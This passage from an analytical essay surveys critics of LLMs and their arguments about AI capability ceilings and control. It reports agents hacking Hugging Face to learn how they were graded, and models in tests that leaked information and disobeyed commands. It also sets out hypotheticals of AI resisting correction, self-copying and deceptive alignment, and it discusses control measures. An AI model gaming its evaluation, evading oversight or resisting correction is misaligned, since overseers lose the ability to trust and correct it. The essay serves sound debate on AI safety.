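For four years, results on the first version seemed to support Chollet's view of LLMs. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much larger and more capable model, scored only 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). Then in December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* adds that a configuration using 172 times as much computation scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice tasks, but not on the tasks that determined its score.

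Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. In a more guarded Bluesky post the following month, he described the first version as the simplest test of adaptability he could devise. Passing it showed that a system had some fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with something unfamiliar, but was little indication of how close the system was to a person.

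The second version lasted about a year. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best entry in the 2025 competition, which attracted 1,455 teams, scored 24%. Many entrants used what the report calls a refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution to one task, then repeatedly checks and revises it.

When the third version came out, people could solve all of its games and the leading AI systems scored below 1%, according to Chollet (2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives May scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 had a nearly perfect score. The later scores below are from ARC Prize's *Results*, whose latest entry is dated 20 November 2026.

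| Date | System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | | |
| December 2024 | o3 (early version) | 75.7% | | |
| 2025 | Best competition entry | | 24% | |
| March 2026 | Leading systems | | | below 1% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
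| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The rise on version 3 was a little less sudden than it looks, because the scores depend heavily on the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two set-ups. In the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. In the second, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories with OpenAI's own tools. It scored 99.9% in that set-up, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. The high scores in the table probably come from the second set-up, since the figure for GPT-6 matches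 its score there.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the fair comparison with GPT-5.6 is 62.7% against 7.8%, still an enormous jump. Chollet has defended some use of companies' own tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out software built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. That seems reasonable, because people playing the games also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

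The easier human benchmark cannot account for much of the rise either. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human players were roughly 500 members of the public, not selected by ARC Prize for skill at puzzles. Before the launch, the foundation expected people to remain more efficient than machines even once machines could finish the games. It now says that this holds for brute-force methods, but that the best models play about as efficiently as people once they have grasped how a game works.

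People are still far cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, while a full run of the model cost between $17,000 and $50,000. But Chollet's definition measures efficiency by how much experience a system needs, and by that standard the model did better than the human players.

### How much of the thesis is left

When version 3 came out, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards general intelligence, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported. The improvement took less than six months. His foundation has largely kept to that view, describing GPT-6 Astra as meaningful progress towards generalization but adding that it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

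The way the model played is at least as hard to reconcile with the thesis as its score. In 2024, Chollet told Carroll that LLMs cannot really model a situation described to them, especially in quantitative terms. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented an algebraic shorthand to keep track of objects and plan moves. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding a route, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' movements, and checked its predictions against what happened. Chollet had said that curve fitting could not produce an exact rule for a new situation, but the model wrote such rules for these games.

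He can accept this without giving up his view of LLMs. According to an article in The Decoder, he sees a turning point in 2024, when researchers moved from making models bigger to test-time adaptation, which lets a system change its approach while working on a new problem. In the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". This claim is narrower than the one he made to Carroll, that LLMs cannot invent anything. It concerns the first stage of building an LLM, so a company could agree with it and still expect to reach general intelligence by adding better reasoning to its existing models. LeCun's ceiling claim has narrowed in much the same way.

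In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* still presented Chollet's 2024 view that LLMs are a dead end as his settled belief. It also said that no LLM had come close to succeeding on the ARC-AGI tests, although GPT-6 had scored 99.95% on the hardest of them the month before.

There are better reasons for doubt. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach risks tying general intelligence so closely to one class of puzzle that the tests measure only skill at those puzzles. Developers might also have made large numbers of similar games to train on, in which case high scores could reflect the amount of training rather than an ability to generalize, a problem Chollet described in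 2019. *PotARCin* (2026) raises the related question of whether a model that produces the right grid in the first version of ARC has learned a rule it can apply to closely related problems, or only enough to solve that one.

Some results suggest that a model that does well on one version may do badly on the next. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on version 1 and 78.1% on version 2 in October 2026, but 5.81% on version 3. A sceptic can reasonably expect scores to drop again on a fourth version. But systems developed from LLMs have beaten every version so far, and the interpolation thesis gives no reason to expect the next one to be different unless someone can say which tasks are too far from the training data.

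### Chollet on the danger of AI

Chollet published his best-known argument about risk in November 2017, in the essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued against the idea that a machine slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better machine, which would design a still better one, and so on until machines were far more intelligent than humans.

Chollet argued first that intelligence is always tied to a particular body and environment. A human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it developed to control a human body in human surroundings. He also thought that most of what people call human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, tools, books and institutions, so a cleverer brain would soon run into the limits of its environment. Finally, he pointed out that self-improving systems already exist, such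 as science, where discoveries are used to make further discoveries. Science advances at a roughly steady pace despite exponentially growing effort, because each advance exposes a new bottleneck. He expected AI to develop the same way.

This argument is about speed. If it is right, people will have more time to prepare, as they would if general AI arrived late. The essay's argument still allows for machines helping to improve AI, as long as the process does not accelerate out of control. ARC Prize is now exploring how to test for recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes better AI.

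Chollet is also known for complaining that general intelligence is taking too long. In 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards it by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet explains that Chollet thought LLMs were drawing money away from other approaches. Since he regrets the delay, he presumably thinks general AI would be good to have, but that is not a reason to expect people to control it.

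His definition of intelligence does not supply one. It measures how efficiently a system learns and leaves open what goals the system has. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a similar point, that the definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. The third version of the test requires a player to identify a goal, but only the one that the designers have hidden in the game.

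None of these arguments shows that people could control a general AI system once it existed, by correcting it or shutting it down.

### The successor at Ndea

Chollet's research company, Ndea, is trying to build AI that solves new problems by writing programs, a method called program synthesis. According to The Decoder, its system would work like a software engineer who draws on existing tools and code. It would keep a library of useful building blocks, combine them to solve each new problem, and add any new ones it discovered.

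There are far too many possible programs to try them all. Suppose that the library contains 100 operations for changing coloured grids, such as finding enclosed areas or changing a colour, and that a task needs five of them in the right order. There are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible sequences. Chollet wants to use a neural network to guess which operations are likely to work, because he thinks neural networks are good at guessing. If the network can narrow the choice to five operations at each step, only 5⁵, or 3,125, sequences remain. The system can run each one on the example grids and keep those that reproduce every example exactly. Chollet recommended to Carroll a similar combination, in which an LLM suggests where to look and a symbolic search finds the exact answer.

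A program found this way might work far outside the examples, as the rule about repeating waves does. It would also have a safety advantage because people could in principle read it, unlike the billions of weights in an LLM. That advantage would shrink as the library filled up with building blocks the machine had invented. The check against the examples would show only that a program fits them. If every example grid contained a single outline, a program that fills all enclosed areas and one that fills only the largest would both pass, and people would find out which one they had when the system was given a grid with two outlines.

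Chollet says he hopes the approach will make discoveries. He told Carroll that real invention by machines has come from open-ended searches through spaces with so few limits that no human could foresee everything in them. His example was genetic algorithms, which copy, mix and randomly alter candidate solutions and keep the best. With the right design, he said, they could invent "entirely new systems that no human could anticipate". According to The Decoder, Ndea aims to build AI that is as flexible and inventive as human programmers and improves itself through experience. People can sometimes control a machine whose inventions they cannot foresee by restricting what it can do or by checking its work before they use it. But they would have to add those restrictions themselves, because a search for the program that best solves a problem does not include them.

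## Other critics who expect little danger

LeCun expects people to control general AI because of how they will design it. Several other prominent sceptics also expect little danger, but for different reasons, some of which contradict each other.

### Common sense and good intentions

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote a popular introduction to AI, thinks a machine with general intelligence would be too sensible to pursue its goal in a monstrous way. Mitchell (2019) replied in a New York Times essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had warned that people will lose out to a more intelligent machine if they give it the wrong objective. His example was a climate control system that has to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do it by reducing the human population to zero.

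Mitchell answers that such a machine would lack common sense and so would not be generally intelligent. She describes human intelligence as a tightly integrated system, in which emotions, desires and a sense of self cannot easily be separated from reasoning. In her view, a general AI would develop its objectives along with the rest of its intelligence, by living among people, and "common sense, values and social judgment" would temper how it pursued them. She admits that she can't prove this.

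Mitchell wrote that the best machines "remain far below the level of humans" outside narrow domains such as chess, and that general AI would take many decades, if not centuries. She made this estimate three years before ChatGPT, and it doesn't imply a limit on what any particular method can achieve. Machines have since gone far beyond board games. But a much earlier arrival of general AI would not undermine her argument about values, because that argument concerns what general intelligence is.

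Two different mistakes could cause Russell's disaster. The machine might take its instruction too literally and fail to understand that people wanted to be alive to enjoy the restored climate. Or it might understand this and carry on anyway, because its objective is a level of carbon dioxide and doesn't include human survival. Common sense would prevent the first mistake but not the second. It might even make the second worse, since a machine that can predict people's objections can also work out what to hide from them.

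Mitchell has an answer to this, because she lists values alongside common sense. She claims that a machine could not understand people well without coming to share some of their values. The evidence is that human beings, the one clear case of general intelligence in 2019, have social emotions as well as reason. This shows that reason and social emotions can occur together, but not that they must. People who grew up in the same society and understand equally well what others want still differ a great deal in how much they care about it.

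She also doubts that a machine could combine human breadth with a computer's speed. She borrows an argument from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". People's neurons perform elaborate calculations, yet nobody can use those calculations to add up a grocery bill, and Hofstadter saw no reason why an intelligent program should have better access to its own circuits. But a program that adds slowly can use a calculator, much as GPT-6 Astra wrote small programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games.

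Mitchell expects a general AI to behave decently, but she does not make the control claim. She says that its objectives "will not be easily 'inserted' or 'aligned'", so its makers would not get to choose them, and she does not explain how people would correct it if it behaved badly. Her later comments have been more about the people who worry about AI. In a December 2022 column quoted by Mind Matters (2022), she wrote that AI alignment "looks something like a religion" to many outsiders. The following year, she joined LeCun at the Munk Debate in Toronto to argue that AI is not an existential threat.

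### A map without motives

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer and later founded the brain research company Numenta, takes the opposite view of goals. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that intelligence and motivation are separate, so engineers can build intelligence without motivation.

Hawkins thinks that a fairly simple learning algorithm could produce general intelligence, but that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is the wrong one. In an interview quoted on a forum page, *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*, he refers to "more limited forms of AI, such as ChatGPT". He would instead copy the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. In 2020 he guessed that researchers would understand it well enough within 20 years. He is confident about safety even though, according to the summary of a podcast, Life With Machines' *AI Isn’t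 Intelligent*, he expects AI that works like the brain to surpass human intelligence eventually.

The circuits of the neocortex look much alike everywhere, whether they handle sight, touch or language, and in blind people the visual areas take on other uses. Hawkins infers that the whole neocortex runs a single learning algorithm that builds a model of the world. Drives such as hunger and fear come from older parts of the brain, which engineers would not have to copy. A machine that copied only the neocortex would be like a map, which people can use for good or ill but which "has no motivations on its own". LeCun and Zador reached a similar conclusion in Scientific American from the fact that machines have not evolved.

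Hawkins adds that engineers will build in safety features, just as they have built cars that brake for an obstacle even while the driver is pressing the accelerator. He also thinks a machine could become a menace only if two improbable things happened. It would have to accept its first instruction and ignore all later ones, which nobody would design it to do, and it would have to seize so much of the world's communications, factories and transport that nobody could stop it.

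Byrnes accepts most of this account of the neocortex but rejects the conclusion. His objection starts from Hawkins's concession that nobody wants to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying around in the sunlight. A useful machine needs some source of motivation. Hawkins uses an imaginary conversation to illustrate how the brain provides it. The older brain is hungry, and the neocortex calmly reports two places to find food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The older brain reacts to the word "tiger" and vetoes the second plan. Byrnes calls a machine's equivalent of the older brain the Judge, and asks what its designers would put in it.

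He assumes that the Judge would have to be fairly simple, because a Judge that understood the world would need motives of its own, which would recreate the problem. But a robot building a Mars colony needs an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs lubricant. A simple Judge doesn't know what lubricant is. It can learn to approve of lubricant only because plans that include it lead to an oxygen machine, and it has already learned to approve of oxygen machines because they lead to a colony.

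This arrangement can go wrong in two ways. First, the designers' rule may only approximate what they want. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company and whose Judge approves of a higher share price. The machine makes good decisions for a year or two while it works out how to hack the stock exchange. Second, the approvals that the Judge learns along the way may drift from the original rule. Hawkins gives an example himself when he describes how the neocortex can, and in his view should, thwart the older brain.

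A machine can ignore its second instruction even if no one designed it to. Byrnes adapts an example of Russell's, in which a robot wants only to fetch coffee and sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. The robot predicts that hearing the request will make it want to fetch tea, so the coffee will never arrive. The Judge is still scoring plans by whether the coffee arrives, so it rejects that future and approves a plan in which the robot turns off its microphone. Many harmless goals can similarly lead a machine to protect itself, copy itself or resist correction, a pattern that researchers call instrumental convergence.

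Built-in safety features would meet the same difficulty. A car's automatic brakes work because the car doesn't try to get around them. If designers added a module that blocked a robot from copying its own software, a robot with a reason to copy itself would look for a way around it, and the robot would be much more intelligent than the module.

Perhaps engineers could leave out the Judge and build only the map, as a machine that answers questions and has no goals. Byrnes found this attractive for a while but came to doubt it. He thinks people would want robots anyway, and that a machine without rewards might not be very intelligent, because solving a hard problem involves choosing which idea to pursue and when to give up on it. The history of language models gives some support to the second point, since the reasoning models that did so well at mathematics had learned from rewards as well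 as from predicting text.

Byrnes has shown that designing a safe Judge is an open problem, though not that it is impossible, and Hawkins does not address it. Of the critics considered here, Hawkins is closest to LeCun, since he makes both claims and the second is about a particular successor to current AI. In 2024 he created the non-profit Thousand Brains Project to turn his theory into AI that learns by sensing and moving, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*. If the project produces AI that can run a robot on Mars, that AI will need a Judge, which someone will have to write.

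### Keeping power away from the machine

Hawkins's point that a machine would have to seize the world's infrastructure suggests a defence that doesn't depend on the machine's goals. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed this defence at length. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".

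Narayanan and Kapoor expect little danger, but not because they think AI capabilities will hit a ceiling. In *The newsletter at a glance*, they sum up an essay from June 2024 with the line "Scaling will run out. The question is when." But scaling is only one way of improving AI, and ten months later they accepted that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on distinguishing a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to modify its environment. They argue that people lose control only if a system's growing capability gives it power and it then uses that power against them. Alignment researchers mostly try to prevent the second step by giving systems good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first, using methods from other branches of engineering. The principle of least privilege limits a system's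 access to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop the system when it crosses a preset limit, auditors and live monitoring check for odd behaviour, and designers make its actions reversible where they can.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect to have time, because a new method has to become a product, and people have to reorganize their work around it, before it changes much. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners had to redesign their factories first. Where mistakes can do serious harm, caution slows adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a machine that takes orders too literally would fail early in this process. If someone told a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and it stole them,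 its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

This sort of trial would catch a machine that misunderstands people, but one that understood them and had other aims could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as "a mere engineering problem". They expect advances in AI to make deception easier to detect, and they point out that developers can examine the inside of a system, although how much this helps depends on how well developers can interpret what they find.

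Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument covers methods that nobody has invented yet, but only up to a point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system could not overcome them merely by improving its own design. On this view, a new learning algorithm would gain access to banks and hospitals as slowly as the old one. Their original essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but they write "We do not know" about what comes after it. They think planning for that later period now would be as futile as trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

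So the control claim applies to a successor only if it arrives gradually and stays within the range of abilities they have in mind. They acknowledge the second condition, saying that control will be much easier if AI systems turn out not to be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. To make this testable, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

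The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI improves itself until it far surpasses people. Its direct reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, points out that human forecasting has kept improving, from professional pundits to individual "superforecasters" to teams with software. At each stage, it would have been wrong to assume that the best current performance was the limit of what is possible, and the group sees no reason to think that assumption is correct today.

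The two sides also disagree about how fast AI is spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project cites another in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says most of this use bypassed their institutions. Both sets of figures may be right. The group also observes that AI companies use their own newest models immediately, with little regulation to delay them. This matters more for control, because a dangerous system would probably appear inside one of these companies before others began using it.

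The group agrees that control methods are valuable while AI is about as capable as people. Once AI becomes more capable than that, the group thinks espionage is the better comparison. An intelligence agency with excellent computer security still worries about whether its own staff are working for the enemy, because no security is good enough to make their loyalty irrelevant.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate the size of the danger. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled whether it would. The AI Futures Project replies that in early March 2020 people dismissed the new coronavirus in much the same way, because forecasts of a pandemic relied on unproven assumptions.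 Not knowing whether a risk is zero is a good reason to research it, but it does not justify acting as though the answer were already known.

During an evaluation in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. The agents had not reached the market, so slow diffusion offered no protection. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions".

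Narayanan and Kapoor still think that known methods would have prevented the incident. They also find it somewhat reassuring that the agents misbehaved conspicuously while they were bad at covering their tracks and far from able to do serious harm, as one would hope if danger grows gradually. But Narayanan and Kapoor now say that controlling AI agents is "not a solved problem" and that keeping control of more capable ones will take research into better methods. In 2025 they thought that people could manage without technical breakthroughs. They may still think so, but the claim now depends on companies and governments investing enough to keep up.

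*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, calls official efforts to make society more resilient underwhelming. It also explains that the argument from slow diffusion applies to jobs and not to deliberate misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to adopt anything. An AI system acting on its own would not have to wait for adoption either.

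### Superintelligence as science fiction

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the machines that they expect people to control, but Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at the French research institute Inria, thinks the subject hardly deserves attention. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the newspaper Libération, Cerf (2026) asked him about the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon, a junior researcher, had posted that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", as Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports. Jordan said that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" and that much of the debate about it is science fiction too.

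Jordan criticizes present methods less strongly than LeCun or Chollet does. In the abstract of a talk at the Collège de France, he wrote that the way forward lies "not simply in more data and computation". He thinks AI research has neglected how much of human intelligence is social and cultural, and he wants it to draw on economic ideas such as markets and incentives. This is a reason to think scaling is not enough, but it doesn't imply a limit on what language models could do as parts of a larger system.

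Jordan comes closest to arguing against superintelligence in his reply to Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and takes the risk of extinction seriously. According to Jordan, Hinton thinks that researchers have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. They could then make as many copies as they liked and combine what the copies learned, leading to exponential growth and superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. The first step and the exponential growth are open to doubt. But copying is routine for software, and the Hugging Face incident involved hundreds of agents at once. A machine also doesn't have to work like a brain to be dangerous, so the other arguments for concern would hold even if Hinton were wrong about the brain.

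Jordan spends more of the interview on motives. He says that young researchers who resign want attention and a feeling of virtue, and that executives who talk of saving humanity are preparing the excuse they will give shareholders when they miss their targets. He may be right about some of them, but a company can exaggerate a danger for bad reasons and still be building something dangerous.

When the conversation turned to real machines, Jordan said something closer to the control claim. He blamed the Hugging Face incident on "bad engineering practices", saying that OpenAI had let its agents do whatever they wanted and had encouraged them. He said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. The notes to an interview he gave in May 2026, *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, list a chapter called "Safety is a property of the whole system",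 which suggests that he would look for safety in the same places as Narayanan and Kapoor. But this view concerns the agents that companies have now. He does not say whether good engineering would be enough to control a system more capable than its engineers, because he doesn't accept that anyone needs to plan for one.

Jordan's refusal is only as strong as his reasons for thinking the system imaginary. The AI Futures Project mocks the idea that superintelligence is too vague to discuss. It cites a spoof paper which claims to prove that no machine could be larger than a human, since "size" might mean height, weight or volume, even though jumbo jets are clearly larger than people. This reply doesn't quite apply to Jordan, because he told Libération that the concept of superintelligence is not absurd. His objection has to be that nothing like it is in prospect, and he offered little evidence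 for that.

The evidence against Jordan's view has grown since he spoke. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, then announced that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Jordan could fairly dismiss Wang's statement as another executive's bid for attention, but the proof is harder to dismiss. It doesn't amount to superintelligence, but it makes "science fiction" a less adequate answer than it was in October.

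### What each kind of optimism rests on

| Critics | View of present methods | Source of optimism | Control claim about future general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | Far from general intelligence (in 2019) | The nature of intelligence | No; she expects good sense, not obedience |
| Hawkins | Deep learning is the wrong algorithm | The absence of drives | Yes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Scaling will run out, but capabilities will keep growing | Institutions | Yes, for AI that advances gradually, and with more conditions since 2026 |
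| Jordan | More data and computation are not enough | Disbelief in superintelligence | No; he sets the question aside |

Mitchell believes goals and values are inseparable from general intelligence, and Hawkins believes they are separable, so anyone who cites both arguments as reassurance is relying on at least one that is false. Engineers cannot build the map without motives that Hawkins describes if Mitchell is right, and a machine could be highly intelligent without any of the values she relies on if he is. Jordan's case for optimism would no longer hold if someone built the machine he doesn't expect. Of the proposals discussed here, only Narayanan and Kapoor's precautions would still be of some use if somebody built a general AI with the wrong goals, and they have said that the work of making them strong enough is unfinished.

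## Critics who accept the ceiling claim and still expect danger

Most of the critics discussed so far doubt that LLMs can reach general intelligence and are not very worried about whatever system does. Others doubt LLMs just as much but expect that system to be dangerous.

### Gary Marcus and the dress rehearsal

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has criticized LLMs for years. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he called them "deeply flawed imitators" and said society was betting a trillion dollars on general intelligence being close, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He thinks LLMs will never reach general intelligence unless developers combine them with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he also thinks the big companies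 have quietly begun to do this. His ceiling claim, like LeCun's and Chollet's, therefore applies to language models on their own, not to everything companies build around them.

Marcus is not reassured by the weakness of LLMs. "You can't really align them", he said in December 2025, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Developers can tell an LLM not to make things up or harm people, and it may do so anyway, which he blames on the lack of a world model. LeCun agrees about the cause but concludes that a different design will solve the problem, while Marcus concludes that people need "a much stronger solution to the alignment problem" than they have. He called LLMs a dress rehearsal for general AI, and efforts to control them are going badly so far. When Anthropic reported tests in which models leaked sensitive information to competitors and often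 disobeyed direct commands, Marcus wrote that nobody in the industry had a clue how to stop it.

Marcus has also become more pessimistic about extinction. In May 2025 he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a catastrophe was likely but human extinction was extremely unlikely, because people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the world. He also thought AI was unlikely to be malicious any time soon. He then raised his estimate in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, because of what could happen if power, recklessness, incompetence and indifference came together. These are mostly faults of the people in charge of AI, and a better algorithm would not correct them.

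Marcus favours a neurosymbolic successor, in which neural networks recognize patterns while conventional programs plan and reason. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he describes a Tufts University experiment based on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Three discs take at least 7 moves and four take at least 15, but one short procedure solves the puzzle at any size. With three blocks in place of discs, the neurosymbolic system succeeded 95% of the time and the best of the purely neural robot-control models 34%. With four blocks, which none of the systems had practised, the neurosymbolic system succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models always failed.

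The result is good evidence that a planner given the rules generalizes better on this puzzle. This reliability is part of control, since people cannot direct a machine that fails unpredictably. But a planner will plan for whatever goal it has, and the experiment did not test whether a hybrid would have the right goal or accept correction.

Some researchers in the field expect hybrids to be easier to align. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, proposes "alignment via knowledge sharing" in place of alignment through reinforcement learning. Explicit rules have advantages, because people can read them and a planner can treat them as binding. However, like the constraints in LeCun's design, they protect people only from harms the machine recognizes, and in a hybrid a neural network would have to recognize them.

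Marcus does not make the control claim. Assodigitale's *Gary Marcus* reports that he called for hybrid systems and independent tests at a meeting of Nobel laureates at the Vatican in 2026. The tests would take place before companies release their most advanced models and would be similar to those that American regulators require for drugs. He apparently does not expect better designs to make outside checks unnecessary.

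### A successor that arrives without warning

Marcus thinks controlling AI will still be a problem after LLMs are superseded. Byrnes thinks the problem will get worse, and wrote in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that he would be slightly less worried if LLMs were enough to transform the world.

He complains that people often treat the limits of LLMs as an answer to concerns about AI in general. The blogger Sarah Constantin, for example, agreed in her essay "Why I am not an AI doomer" that general AI is possible, that it would kill everyone by default, and that giving it human values is hard and perhaps impossible. She doubted only that it would come soon and from scaling LLMs. Another writer, Venkatesh Rao, argued that a language model would not become a powerful agent but that an AI with a robot body might. He treated this as a reason not to worry, although people are already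 building robots.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes bases his own forecast on the human brain. Like Hawkins, he thinks the cortex runs a single learning algorithm, and he infers that it is fairly simple because the instructions for building it have to fit in the genome. This one design has produced farming, science and rockets without modification. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, but it must exist, and he does not think LLMs have it. He doubts that they will ever be able to conceive a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, however much developers improve them.

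He expects the missing algorithm to need very little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system to human level, using about a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022.

Byrnes also expects progress to be abrupt once the new method does anything impressive. An LLM quickly acquires much human knowledge by imitation, but imitation gives it no obvious way to go much further. A brain-like system would be more like AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes very little more. Byrnes estimates that researchers would need between 0 and 30 person-years of work to get from the first signs of general intelligence to superintelligence, compared with the millions that the AI 2027 scenario allows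 for. He expects this to take at most two years. In 2025, he thought general AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

If Byrnes is right, many of the reasons for optimism in earlier sections no longer apply. LeCun expects engineers to build machines as intelligent as a cat and improve the guardrails from there, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect new methods to spread slowly through the economy. Byrnes thinks superintelligence will probably appear while its developers are still testing the method, before anyone has deployed an early version. The well-behaved systems that LeCun wants to use as police would not exist yet. Governments could not rely on monitoring large data centres, because tens of thousands of people would have enough hardware to train a superintelligence.

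The numbers are the weakest parts of this forecast. The brain proves that some algorithm can do what people do, but not that a computer could run it on one graphics card or that the last stage of development would be short. Developers might also combine a brain-like algorithm with imitation of human text, which could produce useful intermediate systems and give people more warning. And Byrnes may have underestimated LLMs. In 2025, he used the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that a simple idea can elude people for a long time. Claude helped to prove it in November 2026, which is hard to reconcile with his expectation that LLMs will remain ordinary research aids like Google. If LLMs can help to find his missing algorithm too, it may arrive sooner than he expects.

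Byrnes worries that criticism of LLMs might make matters worse. Almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful describes the work in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He believes they are sincere but mistaken. LeCun fits this description when he contrasts uncontrollable LLMs with a controllable successor. Byrnes also thinks that pausing the training of ever larger models would probably be counterproductive if general AI needs a new algorithm, because researchers would put more effort into looking for one.

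### Why learning from rewards may be worse than imitation

Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that the successor to LLMs would be harder to align than an LLM because its abilities would come from a different source. This added difficulty would make a sudden arrival more frightening.

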